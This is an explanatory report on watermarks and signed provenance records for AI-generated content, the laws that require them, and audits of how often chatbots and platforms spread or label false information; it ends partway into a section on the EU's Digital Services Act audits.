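Even a correctly detected watermark may not show who composed the original text. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If someone writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation will carry the watermark because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for texts that mix human and AI writing, which are probably common.

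### How well marks survive editing

Text watermarks weaken as people edit the text. OpenAI published detection figures in October 2026, when it announced a text watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI said detection was substantially lower for mathematics.

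| Watermark | Content | False positive rate | Share detected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 200 tokens, unedited | 0.003% | 98.4% | Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text, public code | 200 tokens of prose, unedited | 1% | 39% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text, public code | 400 tokens of prose, unedited | 1% | 56–59% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| textGrain | 200 tokens on psychology, unedited | 1% (target) | About 80% | OpenAI |
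| textGrain | 400 tokens on psychology, unedited | 1% (target) | About 95% | OpenAI |
| textGrain | Text with 25% of words changed | 1% (target) | 17% | OpenAI |
| SynthID-O | Images after strong everyday edits | 0.1% | 99.72% | Gowal and colleagues |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different models, texts and thresholds. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it tested, including SynthID for text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison. The table does suggest that image watermarks are far more robust than text watermarks. It also shows that changing a quarter of the words made textGrain miss most marked passages.

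Anthropic says that light editing probably won't fully remove Claude's watermark but that a complete rewrite will. This is consistent with research on similar methods, but "light editing" is vague. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates by mid-August. An editor who finds no mark in a lightly revised article therefore can't tell how much weight to give the result.

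### Is a permanent watermark possible?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker with limited computing power can erase any watermark without significantly reducing the quality of the content, provided the attacker can judge the quality of an output and produce altered versions of it. They expect both conditions to become easier to meet as AI models improve. They also removed several existing watermarks from text and images with only minor loss of quality.

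The general difficulty is that a watermark isn't supposed to affect quality, so for any marked text there should be many unmarked texts that are just as good.

Nemecek and colleagues point out, however, that the proof shows watermarks can be removed but doesn't establish that removing them is easy. A watermark that takes skill and money to erase will still be present in most of what ordinary users produce.

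Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed this family of text watermarks in 2022, agrees in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that a little extra work is enough to remove them. But he points to arguments by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that watermarking will do more good than harm in practice. Many people who pass on AI-generated content aren't trying to hide its origin, and a watermark can still identify their content.

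Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, suggest dropping universal robustness as a legal standard. Instead, a developer would obtain a certificate before releasing its system, each check would produce a signed report, and the developer would recalibrate the detector after release. This would make a company's claims narrower and easier to check, but it wouldn't make the watermarks harder to remove.

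These replies are convincing for everyday uses, such as labelling images in search results or keeping AI-generated text out of training data. They are much weaker for deliberate disinformation, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to remove the watermark. The unflagged posts in the example would then include a disproportionate share of the most harmful ones. But the proof is only about removing watermarks, so a detected watermark is still as strong evidence as before.

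### When a mark points to the wrong source

Watermarks can be copied or imitated, which weakens them as evidence of where content came from. For example, if someone adds a copied watermark to a genuine photograph of a politician taking a bribe, a detector may classify the photograph as AI-generated or AI-edited, and the politician can dismiss it as fake. A forged watermark could also make a company appear responsible for harmful content that its system didn't produce.

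A detector's published false positive rate doesn't cover copied marks, because it measures how often human-made posts are flagged by accident. If someone put copied marks on 10,000 of the human-made posts in the example, and the detector flagged 90% of them as usual, the share of flagged posts that were AI-made would fall from 95% to about 87%. The damage would be worse if the forger chose a few important posts, since that share would barely change.

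Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as one of the main threats to SynthID. They make each mark depend on the content of its image, so that a mark taken from one image is less likely to work on another. They also suggest that a company keep a compact record of every image it generates. An image would then pass the check only if it had the right mark and matched a stored record. But these records are expensive to keep, and as the collection grows, so does the chance that an unrelated image matches one by accident.

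A watermark can also mislead without being forged. If a journalist uses an AI tool to sharpen a real photograph, the tool may add a watermark, and Google's website will then report that an AI model probably edited or generated the file. That is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the photographed event never happened.

### Who can run the detector

Access to detection tools depends on the company and the type of content. Anyone who signs in to Google's website can check images, video and audio, but Google sets daily limits and bars bulk checks by software. OpenAI lets the public check images and audio, but it limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

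Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who may apply for access, including regulators, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Some businesses can also use the detector to check marks on their own Claude outputs. A member of the public who receives a suspicious message therefore has no direct way to check it for a Claude or ChatGPT text watermark.

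Limiting access to a detector makes sense because anyone who can query it without restriction can test whether they have managed to remove or forge a mark. Releasing the key of an ordinary text watermark would be riskier still, because the same key both creates and detects the mark. But if the detector is secret, everyone else has to trust the company that made it. If a university accuses a student because the detector flagged their work, the student can challenge the result only through that company.

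Researchers have developed schemes in which the company keeps a private key for creating marks and publishes a second key that can only detect them. Anyone can then check a text for the mark without being able to forge it. The public key would still help people who want to remove a mark, since they could use it to check their progress. Nemecek and colleagues mention a compromise in which accredited organisations get fuller access, including the detector's scores, while the public gets less.

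Checking for every company's watermark is also inconvenient. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code, but there is no shared detector for text. If Claude's detector finds no watermark, ChatGPT could still have written the text, so a fact-checker would have to try each company's detector.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models leave a large gap in this system. A company that runs its own model can mark every output before the user sees it, but it loses control of that step when people download the model and run it on their own computers. A law or licence can require them to keep the watermark on, but the developer can't enforce this through its own servers.

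Researchers have tried to train the watermark into a model's weights. This is more promising than relying on separate software, but people who have the weights can also change them, as the fine-tuning experiments on safety training showed. Gowal and colleagues say that security for open models still needs work, and that publishing the watermarking software as well makes removal particularly easy and forgery a greater concern.

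The absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote a text. Even if every commercial chatbot marked its output perfectly, an unmarked text could come from a downloaded model. It could also come from an older system, or from a commercial one that doesn't mark everything. OpenAI, for example, adds its text watermark to ChatGPT by default only in the European Union, while Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide.

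### Checking a mark without the key

An auditor might first ask whether a developer's system adds a watermark at all, which is hard to establish from outside. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without access to Anthropic's detector by repeatedly asking the model to finish a sentence with one of four words. If a watermark is present, the preceding text should push the choice in a consistent direction.

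The standard version of this test detected no watermark in any of ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The same test had detected the watermark in an open model. Desyatirikov then showed that a small change in how the open model's watermark handled the user's prompt could prevent the test from detecting the watermark while the watermark remained active. Claude's watermark may or may not work this way.

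In a redesigned test on Fable, the average share of the most common word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the preceding text, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly spread, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance.

Anthropic later listed the two comparison models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov tested them again in November. On Sonnet 5, the shift rose from 12 to 47 points, with a pattern much like Fable's. On Haiku 4.5, it barely changed. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's results. However, an open model without a watermark had shown a shift of 59 points on the same kind of test. After thousands of requests, an outsider could conclude that the watermark was probably there, but could not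 tell how often Anthropic's detector would find it.

### Testing a developer's claimed rates

Testing a watermark is much easier with access to the detector. Suppose a developer claims that its detector identifies 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, with a false positive rate of 1%. The auditor could generate 1,000 passages through the public product, so that the company can't supply specially marked ones, then mix them with 3,000 human-written passages and submit them all without saying which is which. Some of the human texts should date from before the watermark existed, so that nobody can have used the marked system to write them.

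If the detector catches 800 of the 1,000 marked passages, the true detection rate is probably between about 77.5% and 82.5%. If it flags 30 of the 3,000 human passages, the true false positive rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%. Confirming a lower false positive rate takes more human passages. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 100,000 of them, with no false alarms, to support a claimed rate of 3 in 100,000. Google's limits on its public website would rule out a test of this size, so the auditor would need a separate agreement.

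The auditor must measure the detection rate and the false positive rate at the same threshold. In the green-list scheme, if marked 200-token passages are 65% green on average, a threshold of 4 would catch about 60% of them. Lowering the threshold to 2.3 would catch about 98%, but the false positive rate would rise from 0.003% to 1%. A developer could mislead readers by quoting the detection rate from one setting and the false positive rate from the other. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want developers to release the detector's scores and thresholds as well as its yes-or-no answers.

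The auditor should report results separately for different lengths, languages and kinds of text, not just as one overall rate, and repeat the test after a fixed set of edits. Anthropic warns that some older Claude models may not carry the watermark reliably under certain settings, so the auditor should test more than the default settings. A study for the European Commission (2026) offers five audit criteria: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Its definition of reliability includes how hard the watermark is to forge. But there is no agreed set of texts, edits and thresholds for measuring these criteria, so two honest audits could reach different results.

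Some claims about a watermark can't be tested through its detector. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user or an organisation. But a company could secretly give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues explain that no outside test could distinguish this from a system with one shared key. An auditor would have to inspect how the company creates, stores and assigns its keys, and no body yet exists to carry out or accredit such an inspection.

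## What signed provenance records prove

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. Anyone with suitable software can read them and check the signature, whereas checking for a watermark requires a detector that the watermark's maker usually controls. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the Content Credentials standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), now oversees it.

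### How a camera signs a photograph

Content Credentials rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a code that the signer produces with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this information.

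When someone takes a picture, a camera that supports the standard does the following:

1. It writes down statements about the picture, such as the camera's model and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the image and adds it to the record, so that the record fits only this image.
3. It signs the record with its secret key.
4. It stores the record in the image file with a certificate, which states whose key it is.

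The reader's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record, then checks the signature. Anyone could create a certificate with a famous company's name on it, so the software also looks up the certificate's issuer on a trust list and should check that the issuer hasn't revoked the certificate. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust decisions on the signer's identity. A record can include a trusted time-stamp, which lets readers confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the camera used it.

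### From the camera to a social platform

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, crops and brightens it in an editing program, and posts it online.

| Stage | What a reader can verify | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's file | A camera with a valid certificate signed the record, and nobody has changed the image since | The camera recorded a real scene and its clock was right |
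| The edited file | The editing program signed a new record, and nobody has changed the edited image since | The program checked the original and described the edits correctly |
| The post | Often nothing, because many platforms remove the record | The platform's label, if there is one |

The editing program adds its own record and keeps the camera's. A reader can still check the camera's signature, but needs the original picture to compare it with the camera's hash. C2PA recommends adding a record only at significant moments, such as when the photographer exports the finished image, because signing takes time and computing power. The reader therefore gets the program's summary of the edits, without separate proof of each one.

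Platforms usually shrink and compress uploaded images. This changes the file, so the old hash would no longer match even if the platform left the record in place. To keep the chain intact, the platform would have to sign a new record or link to the original.

The signatures in this example belong to a device and a program. To attach their name to the photograph, the photographer or a news agency has to add another signature, using a separate standard described in CAWG's *Identity Assertion*.

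### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with control of the signing key signed the record and that the file has not changed since. If the key is stolen, the signature no longer proves who signed.

The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. The photographer could have staged it or photographed a picture on a screen. It also doesn't prove that the caption is right, because people usually write captions in the post, outside the signed file. The record can help readers catch a false caption if they can see it. For example, a date from three years ago would show that a photo of a supposedly new flood is old, provided the camera's clock was right.

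A missing signed record is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. If only ten of 1,000 real photographs reach readers with a camera's signed record, and none of 1,000 fakes do, then 990 of the 1,990 pictures without a record are real. Finding no record lowers the chance that a picture is real from 50% to 49.7%.

AI companies also sign records stating that their systems made an image. These records are good evidence of AI origin when present, but anyone who wants to pass the image off as a photograph can remove them, for example by taking a screenshot. A press photographer, by contrast, will want to keep the camera's record. Content Credentials are therefore better at helping honest people support their claims than at catching people who lie.

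### The Nikon certificates

In August 2025, Nikon launched a beta signing service on its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work needs to be highly trustworthy. Within days, Adam Horshack, a Z6 III owner, found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. The camera has a multiple-exposure mode that combines several pictures into one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), in this mode it would accept a picture from a second camera that had no signing function and then sign the result.

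Horshack then used AI to generate an image of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign it. The signed image passed validation. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that this only stopped more users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

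The cryptography had worked. A genuine Nikon camera had signed the pug image, and nobody had altered the file afterwards. But the camera had not taken the picture, so the signed record was wrong about its origin. Time-stamps would not have separated the forgeries from genuine photographs, because the flaw was there from the start. Revoking every certificate was probably the only safe option, even though it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong.

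Revocation works only if the reader's software checks for it. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other verification sites still accepted the false images, so two readers could check the same file and get different results. Horshack was demonstrating a flaw, so the case isn't evidence that such forgeries are common.

### Whether records reach the viewer

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained a record with the phrase "Created using Generative AI". Reporters then posted the video on eight social platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to click to open the video's description to see it. Google, which owns YouTube, sits on C2PA's steering committee, as do Meta and Microsoft.

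Indicator, a news site, ran a larger test the same year, which shows how often platforms fail better than a single video can. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

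Indicator repeated the exercise in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved. However, the results depended on which tool had made a file and which device Indicator used to upload it, so a different mix could produce quite different rates.

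These tests measured whether viewers saw a label, and a missing label can have several causes. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from meta.ai, so no platform could have read them. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, also said it was concerned by reports that Meta labelled only part of its own tools' output. In other cases, a platform reads the record but does not show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms use the data internally.

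The labelling rates also don't measure how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. A platform could reach 100% by labelling everything, so a future audit should upload real photographs as well.

### Adding a watermark

A watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive when a platform removes the signed record. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in most cases no single technique is good enough. AI companies that sign the code must therefore add both a signed record and a watermark to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs.

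If someone removes the record from an AI-generated image, the company's detector can still find the watermark. Some watermarks can also carry an identification number. If the company has kept a copy of the record under that number, a reader could learn the image's history as well as its AI origin.

A watermark could also help expose a false camera record. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen, the camera will sign it as an ordinary photograph, but the original watermark may still be there. Bontcheva and colleagues say watermarks should survive changes such as filming a screen or scanning a printout. A file with both a camera's signature and an AI watermark deserves a closer look, although the photographer may have used an AI tool to edit a real picture.

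Real photographs usually don't have a watermark, so if a platform strips the camera's signed record from the flood picture, the evidence of its origin is gone. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so the code relies on a watermark alone for passages of more than 200 tokens and exempts very short text. Watermarks and signed records don't help if the generator never added them or if someone has removed both.

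A watermark check can also end in a dispute. The Intercept (2026) reported in January that Google's system had detected its watermark in an altered picture of an arrest posted by the White House. Hours later, Google said it could not replicate the result. Other evidence indicated that the picture was altered, including an account from the arrested woman's lawyer, who was present at the arrest, but outsiders could not determine what the detector should have found.

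Under the EU's code, users can ask for a signed copy of a detection result that includes a hash of the file, the time and the detector's identity. In a dispute, this copy would prove what the detector reported about that exact file, but not that the detector was right.

The code also requires companies to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that fact-checkers no longer have to try each one in turn. Companies could, for example, share a detector or put a public signal in each file that indicates which detector to use.

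### The EU's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their text, image, audio and video output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

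Under Article 50(4), those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the authorities that its own method is adequate. The code doesn't set a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against internal ones and can choose to involve independent experts.

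The code also does little about the problem The Washington Post found. AI companies must try to preserve existing records when someone feeds a marked file into their systems, but signatories that run social platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve them. All eight platforms could have removed the record from the Sora video without breaking the code.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the legislature amended it less than two months later. The amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, applies to any generative AI system that people in the state can access. The amendment removed a threshold of one million monthly users and a duty to offer users a visible label. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the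 time, and whether the system created or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free public tool for checking these disclosures.

Text is exempt, and so are minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and removing noise. A journalist who uses AI to sharpen a real photograph therefore doesn't need to mark it as altered by AI, which should prevent some misleading marks.

California requires more of platforms than the EU's code does. A law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, 2026) covers social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search platforms with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera, and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly remove the data if it is technically feasible to keep it.

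This would address the failures in the upload tests, but platforms may ignore data that doesn't follow widely adopted standards. Bontcheva and colleagues report that in June 2026, only signed metadata had such standards for making detection systems work together. A platform might therefore have no duty to look for a company's watermark once the signed record is gone.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extends the rules to cameras, phones and voice recorders that manufacturers first produce for sale in the state from 2028. These devices must embed the manufacturer's name, the model and the time in what they record by default, but users must be able to choose whether to include these details.

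China's rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must verify, disclose and preserve these labels, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). The rules also ban maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and supplying tools for this (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China further regulates AI-generated content*).

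Chinese companies have made visible changes in response to the country's AI labeling rules. Zhipu AI's chatbot displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025). This shows that the company introduced labels, but it doesn't show how many remain when people share the text elsewhere.

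### Which duties an outsider can check

Many of these duties concern files that anyone can create, upload and inspect, so an outsider can test them without the company's permission.

| Duty | Where it applies | What an outsider can test | What the test can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies mark their output | EU, California, China | Generate files and look for the marks | Whether the company marks output under settings nobody tried |
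| AI companies provide a detector | EU, California | Submit marked and unmarked files | What the company's internal tests found |
| Platforms preserve and show records | California from 2027, China | Upload marked files, then inspect the posts | Whether a platform removed a record knowingly |
| Publishers disclose deepfakes | EU | Check known deepfakes for a label | How many unlabelled deepfakes exist |
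| Users declare AI-generated content | China | Check known AI-generated posts | How many users say nothing |
| Camera makers embed disclosures | California from 2028 | Buy a camera and inspect its files | Whether the camera can be tricked in ways nobody tried |

Platforms' duties are probably the easiest to audit, because the auditor knows what was in each file before uploading it. If a platform keeps the record on all 300 independent test uploads, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1% for that mix of files. The mix should include different generators, file types and upload devices, since Indicator found that these affect the result.

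If the record disappears, the auditor has shown that the platform removed it, but California's ban also depends on whether the platform did so knowingly and could have avoided it. Establishing that may take internal documents or evidence from engineers. A published test could still help, because a company that has received the results will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

Checking whether people disclose deepfakes is much harder. An outsider can count the labeled deepfakes but has no list of all those that should be labeled, much as researchers in New York could not tell which employers needed a bias audit. The exemption for reviewed text is also hard to check from outside, because a publisher can say that an editor read an AI-generated article and readers can't see whether this happened.

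Only public authorities can sue over violations of the California Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. In the EU, companies that sign the code must give the authorities their compliance documents and access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request. The public has no such right, so an independent auditor still needs a company's cooperation to learn how it tested its marks.

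## Auditing chatbots and platforms for false information

Watermarks and signed records can show where content came from, but not whether it is true. Outside testers check for false information more directly in chatbots that answer questions about the news and on platforms that spread users' posts. Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions. In the EU, the largest platforms must also hire an auditor every year.

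### The BBC and EBU study

In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025) reports that 271 journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own.

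The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, but only 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included answers with no direct sources.

The definition of an error changes which assistant looks worst. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. It did best on factual accuracy alone, though, with significant issues in about 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. But it did worst on direct quotes.

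The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because the assistants compete with them for audiences and the report calls for publishers to have more control over their content. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison fairer, but it couldn't stop journalists from judging all of them harshly. Project teams rechecked every issue journalists had rated significant, which should have removed some unfair ratings.

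The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although EBU (2025) had said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The figures describe assistants from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, and the assistants may have improved considerably since then. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round.

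### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on claims it has already found to be false. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, the company asks each chatbot about ten of these claims in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to create misinformation. Analysts classify each of the 30 answers as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

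In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May, but its public page for that edition gives no overall rate, and readers must provide contact details to download the report.

The trend in an audit's results can reverse depending on whether refusals count as successes. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported the first two rows of this table, and the third is calculated from them by subtraction.

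| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

In 2025, chatbots repeated false claims nearly twice as often as a year earlier, but they also debunked them more often. The failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if non-responses count as failures along with false answers, as they do in NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate". Someone worried about propaganda might prefer a chatbot that says nothing to one that repeats a false claim, but the 2025 chatbots would be more helpful to someone checking whether a rumour is true. The BBC and EBU left refusals out of their results, which made little difference because assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

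Ten claims are also a small sample. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a fail rate of 25%, down from 40% in June. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so much of the change probably came from the choice of claims. Rates for individual chatbots are even less certain. In August 2025, Claude repeated falsehoods in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 17%, according to Euronews (2025), which is three and five answers out of 30.

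NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because high failure rates make the data and red-teaming it markets look more necessary. Its report pages invite readers to ask about working with the company, and its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) offered people at AI companies a version that named the chatbots, which the public version did not. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders would find them easier to trust if NewsGuard published every prompt and answer after each test.

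### How the questions change the result

In a Stanford study, chatbots' accuracy depended heavily on how questions were worded. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou gave chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News articles. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% correctly. The researchers then changed one detail in each question to make its premise false, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the same models' scores fell to between 19% and 70%.

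A chatbot could recognise a false premise and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of those questions correctly. The choice of source also affected the scores. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its articles, so a chatbot that respects those restrictions is at a disadvantage in a test based on BBC reporting.

The most useful recent test compares chatbots with what people might use instead. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

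Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. The first point is fair, so the chatbots' error rate in everyday use may be quite different. Whether the context is useful depends on how people read. For example, Meta AI's answer treated a fabricated news report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and contained no hint of doubt until the sixth paragraph. A careful reader might have noticed it, but NPR reasonably did not count the answer as a debunk.

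| Test | Questions | Who or what decided | Failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU, May–June 2025 | 30 common news questions | Journalists at the broadcasters | A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims, each asked in three ways | NewsGuard's analysts | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, each asked in two ways | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
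| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Same-day news | The BBC's article | A wrong answer | 4–12% |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Same-day news with a false premise | The BBC's article | A wrong answer | 30–81% |

These rates don't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because each test measured something different. The rate also depends on the language of the question. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

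### What a chatbot's error rate leaves out

A well-run test measures how often the chatbots it covers got its questions wrong at the time, but their answers can soon change. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. A repeat of the test would show fewer failures even if Bing handled every other false claim as badly as before.

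Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and some gave inconsistent answers. A single day of testing could easily miss such problems.

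Tests built on known falsehoods are also weak evidence of how chatbots handle breaking news. By the time NewsGuard tests a claim, its staff have already investigated it, and a chatbot with web search may find a published correction. In the first hours after an event, there may be no correction to find. Full Fact found that Grok had mistaken a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for footage of Tel Aviv during Iranian missile attacks.

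These tests measured only how often chatbots answer wrongly, mostly on questions the testers chose. None measured harm to readers. To estimate how many people a chatbot misleads, an auditor would also need to know how often people ask it about false claims and how often they believe its wrong answers.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, which gives it a client's usual power over its auditor. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its DSA duties. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the audit must provide "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use.

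Some duties are specific, such as telling users about decisions on content they have reported. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader, requiring companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to civic discourse and public health. Disinformation matters mainly as a source of these risks.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists three possible audit opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. Auditors can also decline to give an opinion by issuing a disclaimer. After the audit, the company publishes its own report on how it will respond.

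These audits have covered the EU's disinformation code since 1 July 2025. The European Commission says that auditors must check every year whether large platforms that signed the code keep their commitments, and that the code is also a benchmark for compliance with Article 35. European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) says the code's 43 commitments include cutting off money from disinformation and labelling political advertising.

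Companies can withdraw from the code. *Report September 2025* (2025), a report filed under the code, criticizes platforms for dropping key commitments. An auditor can't fault a platform for breaking a commitment it no longer has, but the platform must still comply with Article 35.

The audits first cover the code in their third cycle, 2025–2026, according to the professional magazine Compact. That year's reports were out by 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) introduced a searchable library of them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They describe the reports as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand".

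### X's first audit and its new auditor

The first audit of X is the clearest example of what an auditor can find about these broader risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 audits, from 2024. Three large firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on a company's handling of systemic risk.

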